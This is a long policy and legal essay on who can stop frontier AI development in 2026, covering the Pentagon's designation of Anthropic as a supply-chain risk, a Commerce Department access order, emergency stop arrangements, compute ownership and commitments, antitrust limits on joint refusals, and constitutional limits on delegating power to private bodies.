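Governments can overrule private decisions about AI more forcefully than courts have overruled DigiCert. The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, the first time because Anthropic had refused to supply something.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) traces the dispute to a $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and forbade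 contractors to use them in defence work.

The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August, because that statute concerned sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced its contract in good faith. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that Anthropic "manipulated" its product, in the statute's sense, by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter.

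MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The government's one victory was enough to keep contractors from using Claude in defence work, regardless of the California judge's decision.

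The Pentagon used its power as a customer against Anthropic, and extended that power to its contractors. It did not forbid Anthropic to train models or sell them to the public, but Anthropic says in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* that the Pentagon's actions still cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The appeals court's reasoning should worry other private gatekeepers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. For example, a cloud provider might promise to suspend any customer that loses its safety certificate, and the Pentagon might object if that customer were running a military system. No court has ruled on such a case, but the provider's lawyers would have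 to consider whether the promise could lead the government to designate the provider itself as a risk.

The second, more direct action came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. It had released Fable 5 widely only that week. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced AI.

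Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written justification. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. However, Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls.

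A favourable certificate, a valid insurance policy and a willing cloud provider would not have kept the models available. The government had final authority to compel, and it used that authority without publicly settling whether the models were safe. Its action was aimed at foreign users but also removed a service from Americans, so a state's refusal can be as imprecise as a private gatekeeper's.

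### When two states disagree

A state has final authority over the use of force only where it can enforce its decisions. Suppose the United States orders an American cloud provider to stop serving a model to foreigners, while a German court orders it to keep supplying a hospital. No authority above both countries can normally settle which order the provider must follow. It will probably obey whichever country can hurt it more, by fining it, seizing its data centres or cutting off its supply of chips.

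The German telephone company Telekom Deutschland faced a similar conflict in 2018, when it ended its phone and internet contracts with Bank Melli Iran after the United States restored sanctions against the bank. EU law forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions without permission, but Telekom Deutschland's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that German judges could cancel the termination if the company had acted to comply with the American sanctions, but that they had to weigh the harm it might suffer by violating those sanctions.

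Conflicting legal orders could also prevent the three gatekeepers from acting together. An American cloud provider might have to suspend a developer that its European insurer is legally bound to keep covering, while a certifier in a third country finds no fault with the model. The firms' contracts could assign the resulting costs, but they could not excuse any firm from obeying the law where it operates.

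### A named person who can stop the work

In an emergency, who has the final say matters less than whether anybody can act in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act. A credible claim to such control must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check and a stop that somebody has used or tested. An organisation that has never tested its stop should say so.

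Rosenbacke and colleagues use the collapse of Credit Suisse to show why testing matters. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and had expressed concern about it for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They would therefore make a supervisor record its decisions not to act as well as its decisions to intervene. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may only mean that earlier controls are weak.

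Three partial vetoes don't meet this test on their own. The certifier can detect a problem in the model but can't switch the model off. The cloud provider can, but it may not understand the problem. The insurer has money to lose but may be the last to hear about the problem. So an employee at any of the three firms could sincerely say that the decision belonged to someone else.

A contract could require a named officer at the cloud provider to suspend a job when a named person at the certifier declares an emergency. The two firms could test the procedure twice a year by pausing a harmless job and publishing how long it took. The contract should not require the certifier, cloud provider and insurer all to agree to a stop. If each firm's officer has a 90% chance of recognising an emergency and responding within an hour, and their failures are independent, all three will do so only 73% of the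 time. If any one of them can order the stop, the chance that at least one will do so in time is 99.9%. But under that rule, if each officer raised one false alarm every two years, the developer would face three needless stops in that time.

The person who stops the job doesn't need the final say on whether it should continue, since an independent body can decide whether to extend the stop. This makes the test easier to reconcile with polycentric governance, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also favour. They write that supervisors need supervision too, because there is "no last checker, only the next one." They expect private supervision to need legislation eventually, as it did in New York, where banks once supervised one another through a private clearing house that could inspect and expel members.

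Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, would divide final authority by type of decision. The developer would keep strong authority over whether a frontier model was safe enough to release. The hospital or bank using the model would decide whether it could take a particular action, such as changing a patient's record, because the organisation understands the circumstances and answers for the result. Wang promotes his own system for recording such decisions, so he has an interest in the outcome. His principle that authority should go to those who bear the consequences is sensible when the risk is a mistaken payment. But if a model might help cause a pandemic, the public bears most of the consequences, so the principle points towards a public authority.

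### Reasons, appeals and people outside the contracts

People are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them if they know the reasons and can appeal to somebody who did not make it. The browser makers explained their decisions better than the Commerce Department did. Google published its case against Symantec and Entrust, and Mozilla discussed both companies on a forum where anyone could comment. The department gave Anthropic no detailed explanation in June.

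Anthropic, however, had a better means of appeal than Symantec. Symantec could argue with Google's engineers, but no independent judge could overrule them. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases. The Washington court held that the Pentagon had treated the company fairly because it had promptly given Anthropic notice and reasons and let it contest the decision. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complains that it had no hearing before the designation.

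Even a fair appeal can come too late. The Washington court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's formal designation. At the earlier example's rent of $73 million a month, a developer would spend roughly $500 million on idle hardware in that time. Private gatekeepers would need an appeals panel that could rule within days, with members they could neither choose case by case nor dismiss. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model. Meta funds it through a separate trust and must follow its decisions about individual posts, but can ignore its policy advice. A similar panel for compute could reverse a mistaken suspension but only recommend changes to the standard that caused it.

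Most of the people these decisions affect have not signed any of the contracts. A patient may lose a useful medical tool because a cloud provider suspends a developer, and someone with no connection to either company may suffer a cyberattack because the provider did not suspend the developer. Many also live in countries whose governments have no influence over any of the firms.

Ordinary appeal rules would make this imbalance worse, because a developer has a strong reason to challenge a refusal but no party to the contracts has much reason to challenge an approval. If a panel hears 100 appeals against refusals and none against approvals, every mistake it corrects will make the gatekeepers more lenient. The panel might therefore let outside researchers and public-interest groups challenge approvals. It would need to reject weak complaints quickly, because competitors would have a motive to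 delay one another's models. It would also have to publish enough about each approval for outsiders to find mistakes, including some details the developer would rather keep secret.

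## What the arrangement depends on: scarce compute, independent firms and supporting law

An appeals panel matters only if being refused compute would harm the developer. A developer that could replace its cloud provider within a week would move its work and ignore the panel. A refusal also deserves little trust if the provider is protecting its own AI business or its shares in the developer, and it may be illegal if several providers agreed on it. A government could legalize joint refusals, or even require them, but American courts limit how much government power can be handed to private firms.

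### Who owns the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers worldwide. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. Companies owned roughly 80% of the combined performance, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough because the 500 machines made up only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, but American law could probably reach most of the machines that matter for frontier AI.

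Google, Meta and SpaceX train their models in data centres they own, and Google also designs its own chips, so a refusal by an outside cloud provider would hardly affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Companies publish too little to establish exactly how much frontier compute developers own. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that it competes for compute with much richer companies, many of which own cloud data centres and build rival models.

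Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what a refusal would cost a developer that rents compute. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter of 2026 its customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. The company said this costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its longer contracts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

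Anthropic was only adding to its supply, and replacing a large supplier would be much harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. SpaceX accounts for about $37 billion of that. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic would have to replace compute worth more than a third of that total in a market where it already struggles to buy enough.

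The threat of refusing a developer compute weakens as compute becomes less scarce. If companies built data centres faster than demand grew, a refused developer could rent elsewhere at a discount.

Anthropic is also reducing its dependence on the cloud. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases computing capacity while outside firms provide the buildings, power and day-to-day operations, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* explains. Its largest commitment is a set of five-year leases, worth about $161.2 billion, for Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom. Neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A cloud provider can lock a customer out in minutes, but a company that leases out chips may have to prove a default and then reclaim the hardware, which could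 take months. The leases could make losing a safety certificate a default, but somebody would have to negotiate that term before signing.

### Ways round a refusal

A refused developer could build its own data centre. Anthropic could pay for one, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised most of another $107 billion by selling shares in November. Construction can be quick. xAI said it built the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory. But xAI had the chips, and a developer that hadn't ordered any would have to wait for them. Once the machines were running, no cloud provider could stop the developer from training or deploying a model on them.

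Moving to another cloud is faster. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. It can move inference in small pieces, but it has to move a frontier training run all at once. One provider's refusal might therefore delay training by months but interrupt deployment only briefly, if other providers have spare capacity. Cloud companies could also limit deployment by no longer reselling Claude to their own business customers, although those customers could still buy directly from Anthropic.

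A developer can also go abroad. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there containing Nvidia chips that the United States would not let it buy in China. At eight chips a server, that is about 2,400 chips, far too few for a frontier model. Still, the case shows how easily a developer can take data to chips abroad, and it can bring the finished weights back the same way. A government that wants the business may refuse to recognise another country's certificates, much as some countries register tankers that evade sanctions.

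Training a model abroad is harder at frontier scale, because few places have enough chips and electricity. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it and the United States can restrict supply before the chips reach a data centre. Deployment is much less tied to a place, because a model running in one country can answer users almost anywhere unless their governments block it.

Training across many sites might let a developer avoid depending on any single large provider, but the sites would have to exchange large updates. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, produces an update of about two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. If the chips exchanged updates after every ten-second step, they would spend about 94% of their time waiting. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train alone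 for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps, the chips would work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 160, or about 3% of the time. However, each site's copy of the model diverges from the others between exchanges, which may make the final model worse.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents. The model learned from a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,700 of California's threshold for frontier models. That is too small to show that strangers' computers could train a frontier model, although Google had already trained its largest Gemini model across several of its own data centres in 2023. If the method works at larger scales, it will weaken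 control over training and make large runs harder to notice. It will hardly change deployment, which has never needed a single huge site.

Openly released models are the most serious gap, because anyone can download the weights and use them without permission. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

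If that lag holds, refusing compute to a closed developer for a year would cost it a lot of money but might keep the same capabilities from the public for only a few months. The true lag may be longer, since developers use some models internally before release, and open models may match closed ones on popular tests but not on the most dangerous tasks. Keeping those capabilities from the public for longer would mean also refusing compute to open developers while they train their models. Some of the strongest open developers, such as Moonshot, are in China, where an American provider's refusal may not matter.

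Large clouds could still refuse to run a dangerous open model for their customers, which would limit how widely people used it. But a trillion-weight model compressed to one byte per weight takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one server with eight high-end chips. A criminal who needs a single copy could rent or buy such a server.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's compute contracts also affect whether its suppliers can refuse it. Published totals for these contracts have ranged from $518 billion to more than $900 billion because they count different things. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, and that about 80% of this was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The amounts CNA lists for the six add up to $518.2 billion. Excluding SpaceX's cancelable contracts and the AMD deal, which has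 no fixed price, leaves $413.7 billion, or about 80%.

Anthropic's 26 October prospectus left the total blank. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the prospectus and got $782 billion to $807 billion, including new contracts and a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic planned to use. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion. According to Hindustan Times, this excludes the planned Google chips and AMD because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment.

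| Billions of dollars | Draft reported in September | Deals named on 26 October | Filing of 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom leases | 161.2 | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google cloud | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121.3 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| SpaceX (maximum) | 84.5 | 120.5 | 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | not included | 85.9 | 85.9 |
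| AMD (expected) | 20.0 | 20.0 | left out |
| Further Google chips (planned) | not included | 125–150 | left out |
| Remainder | none | none | about 251.6 |
| **Total** | **518.2** | **782–807** | **895.4** |

The last column assumes that the amounts for Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda did not change that week. Subtracting the named deals from Anthropic's total then leaves about $250 billion, which presumably comes from contracts the October filing mentioned but did not describe. Fortune's lower range of $542 billion to $567 billion, which UA.News reports, adds the planned Google chips to a narrower count of $417 billion in signed agreements.

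On 10 November Anthropic raised its total compute commitments to $900.9 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is either conditional or subject to a right to terminate, which would leave about $682 billion firm.

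These contracts make it harder for Anthropic to switch to a lenient provider. It must pay Google and Amazon their minimums whether or not it uses their chips, so moving its work elsewhere would mean paying twice. But the suppliers also take a risk if they refuse service. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to correct it. If Amazon suspended service over a safety concern and a court ruled that the contract did not allow it, Amazon could lose the whole $110 billion.

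### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and build competing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company, worth about $159 billion at the offer price, and Google owned 13.7%, worth about $147 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* also reports a separate $26 billion share sale to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic's chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers therefore all own part of it.

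OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. That same month, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. To use that right in full, OpenAI must buy enough AMD chips and meet other targets.

Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to run Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. The founders' special share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. But both suppliers still gain when Anthropic becomes more valuable. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock.

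A supplier that cared only about money would refuse a developer if

G > s × V + R

where G is what its own AI business would gain, s is its share of the developer, V is the fall in the developer's value and R is the rent it would lose. Suppose a refusal by Amazon would cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion. Amazon would lose $14.7 billion on its shares and, averaging the minimum payments over ten years, about $11 billion in annual rent. Its own models would have to gain more than $25.7 billion in the first year to make the refusal profitable. Without the shares, $11 billion would be enough.

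This formula does not include the danger posed by the developer's model, which affects the supplier's decision only if the supplier faces liability, a damaged reputation or a legal duty. Competing with the developer makes the supplier too willing to refuse, while owning a stake in it makes the supplier too reluctant, and these biases would cancel out only by coincidence.

The size of the customer adds to the reluctance. One customer, thought to be Anthropic, already provides more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. Nscale and Lambda may be in an even weaker position, since each has promised more than $40 billion of capacity to one customer and would struggle to fill it if that customer left. Amazon and Google have many other customers, so the dependence between them and a large AI developer is closer to mutual.

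Governments might hesitate too. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI proves less profitable than expected, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will never arrive. A refusal on safety grounds that stopped a major developer could have some of the same effects.

A contract can reduce the conflict by letting an outside certifier decide when the provider must suspend service. It could also bar the provider's model-building team from seeing the customer's confidential data. No customer can make Amazon sell its shares, but a legislature could limit such holdings, or require every large provider to follow the same verdict so that none could profit by being more lenient.

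### When competitors agree to refuse

The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. One kind is a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with somebody. Courts have condemned boycotts even when the targets had arguably behaved badly.

In the 1930s, American dressmakers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop cheaper manufacturers from copying their designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild inspected shops, kept a list of offenders, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order to end the boycott. The Guild argued that copying was wrong and harmful, but the Court thought this could not justify the boycott. It also objected that the Guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. A group of cloud providers that inspected developers, judged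 them and jointly refused to serve offenders would look very similar.

The Court later became more lenient, saying in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that judges should weigh the benefits and harms of some boycotts instead of condemning them automatically. But it was less tolerant of groups with market power or control over something that competitors need. A compute boycott would work only if the providers controlled something developers needed, so its legal risk would grow with its effectiveness.

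Safety is not a reliable defence either. In a 1978 case before the Court, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that this was an argument against competition itself, which only Congress could accept. Cloud providers might answer that refusing only developers who failed a specific test would restrict competition much less than the engineers' ban did. No court seems to have decided whether that would be enough.

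Competitors may usually write a safety standard together, provided they don't abuse the process. *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved such an abuse. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a widely used safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel, a small company that had developed a device to shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, won an important customer from the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME committee responsible for the relevant rules. He helped write a letter asking the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman drafted a reply implying that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers.

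Hydrolevel went out of business. The Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The chairman worked for a boiler insurer, so involving an insurer in certification did not prevent the abuse. An AI certifier that fills its committees with engineers from rival developers would run the same legal risk. It could lower the risk by letting a developer challenge an unfavourable interpretation and excluding the developer's competitors from the decision.

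A provider may also refuse customers on its own. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), American law has generally let a company announce its conditions for doing business and turn away customers who don't meet them, although a monopolist has less freedom. If Microsoft independently decides to rent large clusters only to certified developers, and Google later adopts the same policy for its own reasons, they have not made an agreement.

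Cloud providers' refusals to serve a customer could become a boycott if the providers exchange assurances with each other. In a case that an appeals court decided in 2000, the retailer Toys "R" Us had persuaded toy manufacturers to restrict sales to discount warehouses. Each manufacturer was willing to do so only if its competitors did too, and the court treated this as an agreement among the manufacturers. Hadfield and Weingast's theory of enforcement by refusal also depends on each participant expecting others to refuse. A public verdict from an independent certifier might create that expectation lawfully.

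Agreements between a cloud provider and a certifier or insurer are less suspect, because the firms don't compete. Insurers also have a partial antitrust exemption for the business of insurance where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), states accused insurers of conspiring to narrow standard liability policies. The Supreme Court held that agreeing on the terms of a policy was not a boycott, but refusing unrelated business to force others to accept those terms would be. Insurers might therefore be able to agree to exclude AI risks from their policies, but not to deny a developer fire insurance until it changed how it tested its models.

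State approval protects firms from antitrust law less than they might expect. North Carolina's dental board, a state agency on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats, sent dozens of letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board could be liable under antitrust law because the state had not actively supervised it. A supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure behind it, must have the power to veto or change it, and cannot be a competitor in the market. California's SB 813 neither orders cloud providers to refuse developers nor provides for state supervision of refusals, so providers that agreed on a boycott could hardly claim that the state had authorised it.

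By mid-November 2026 Congress did not appear to have passed an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements. The voluntary accord that developers signed with the White House in September is no substitute, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' informal approval of an agreement does not make it legal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress that same month. But thezvi, a newsletter on AI, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept evaluators inside its offices on its own, while the rest of the plan needs the whole industry. An agreement to slow down could look like competitors limiting what they produce.

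Earlier antitrust exemptions suggest what Congress might do. In 2015 it allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats but explicitly did not permit boycotts. A similar law for AI would let providers warn one another about a stolen model but not agree to cut off its developer. The broader Defense Production Act lets officials sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, as long as the government supervises the work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover refusals to supply compute on safety grounds.

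### How much power a state may lend

Congress could avoid the boycott problem by ordering cloud providers to refuse certain developers. If a public agency decided who qualified, a provider would only be carrying out the law. If a private certifier decided instead, the law would raise a harder constitutional question.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made every coal producer follow maximum working hours agreed between the producers of more than two-thirds of the coal and representatives of most miners. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Congress then passed a law that let private boards propose coal prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

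The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Telephone companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission sets using estimates from a private non-profit company. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advised the commission, which made the decisions. So a private body may do much of the technical work if a public one keeps real control over the result.

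Horse racing shows how hard it can be to judge whether that control is real. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. A federal appeals court struck the law down because the Federal Trade Commission had too little power over the rules. Congress then gave the commission the power to change them. In 2024 the same court upheld the authority's rule-making but not its enforcement, because the authority could investigate and punish people without enough government supervision. Two other appeals courts had upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their rulings in light of its decision on the phone fund.

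The closest parallel to a compute cut-off comes from finance. FINRA, the private body that regulates securities dealers, tried to expel Alpine Securities through an expedited process. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked any expulsion until the commission had a chance to review it, because Alpine was likely to win its constitutional argument. A developer that depended on rented chips could make a similar argument if a private certifier's decision automatically cut off its compute.

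A law that gave cloud providers discretion over developers they compete with would raise another objection. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that Congress could not let Amtrak, a passenger railway with its own commercial interests, help write binding standards for the freight railways it shared tracks with. A law that only required Google to check a government register would be much safer legally than one that let Google decide whether Anthropic was careful enough.

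Under these cases, the arrangement is more likely to survive in court if a public agency approves or changes the certifier's standard and can review a refusal before it takes lasting effect. Hadfield's regulatory markets could be vulnerable to legal challenge because competing private regulators would write many of the detailed requirements, while the government mainly judged their results. The FRONTIER Act's private auditors look safer because they would report to public overseers. State constitutions also set limits. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for fighting boll weevils.

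Reviewing a suspension before it takes effect is too slow for an emergency. A short suspension under a contract would not rely on delegated public power, and a statute could require an agency to decide within days whether to extend the suspension. Courts might still object if the government forced every developer to sign such a contract, so the agency would need the power to lift a mistaken suspension quickly.

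Some of the dependencies are within the firms' own control, but others need public law:

| Dependency | Gate it supports | Who can supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that a refused developer cannot quickly replace | Cloud provider | Mostly the market; a state can also restrict chip supply |
| Other providers that honour the refusal | Cloud provider | Each can choose to by contract; only a state can require all of them to |
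| Control over chips that developers own | None of the three directly | A state; chip sellers can set conditions before delivery |
| Control over copies of open models | Cloud provider, for large-scale use only | Neither can supply it reliably after release |
| Decisions free of rivalry and shareholdings | Cloud provider | A contract can appoint an outside judge; only a state can force a supplier to sell its shares |
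| Certifiers that can afford to fail a client | Certifier | A contract can guarantee fees; a state can assign certifiers and revoke licences |
| Liability that makes cover worth buying | Insurer | A state, through its courts and legislature; contracts cover only the parties' own losses |
| Permission for competitors to refuse jointly | Cloud provider and insurer | Only a state |
| A certificate that every developer must have | Certifier | Only a state, with public supervision of the certifier |
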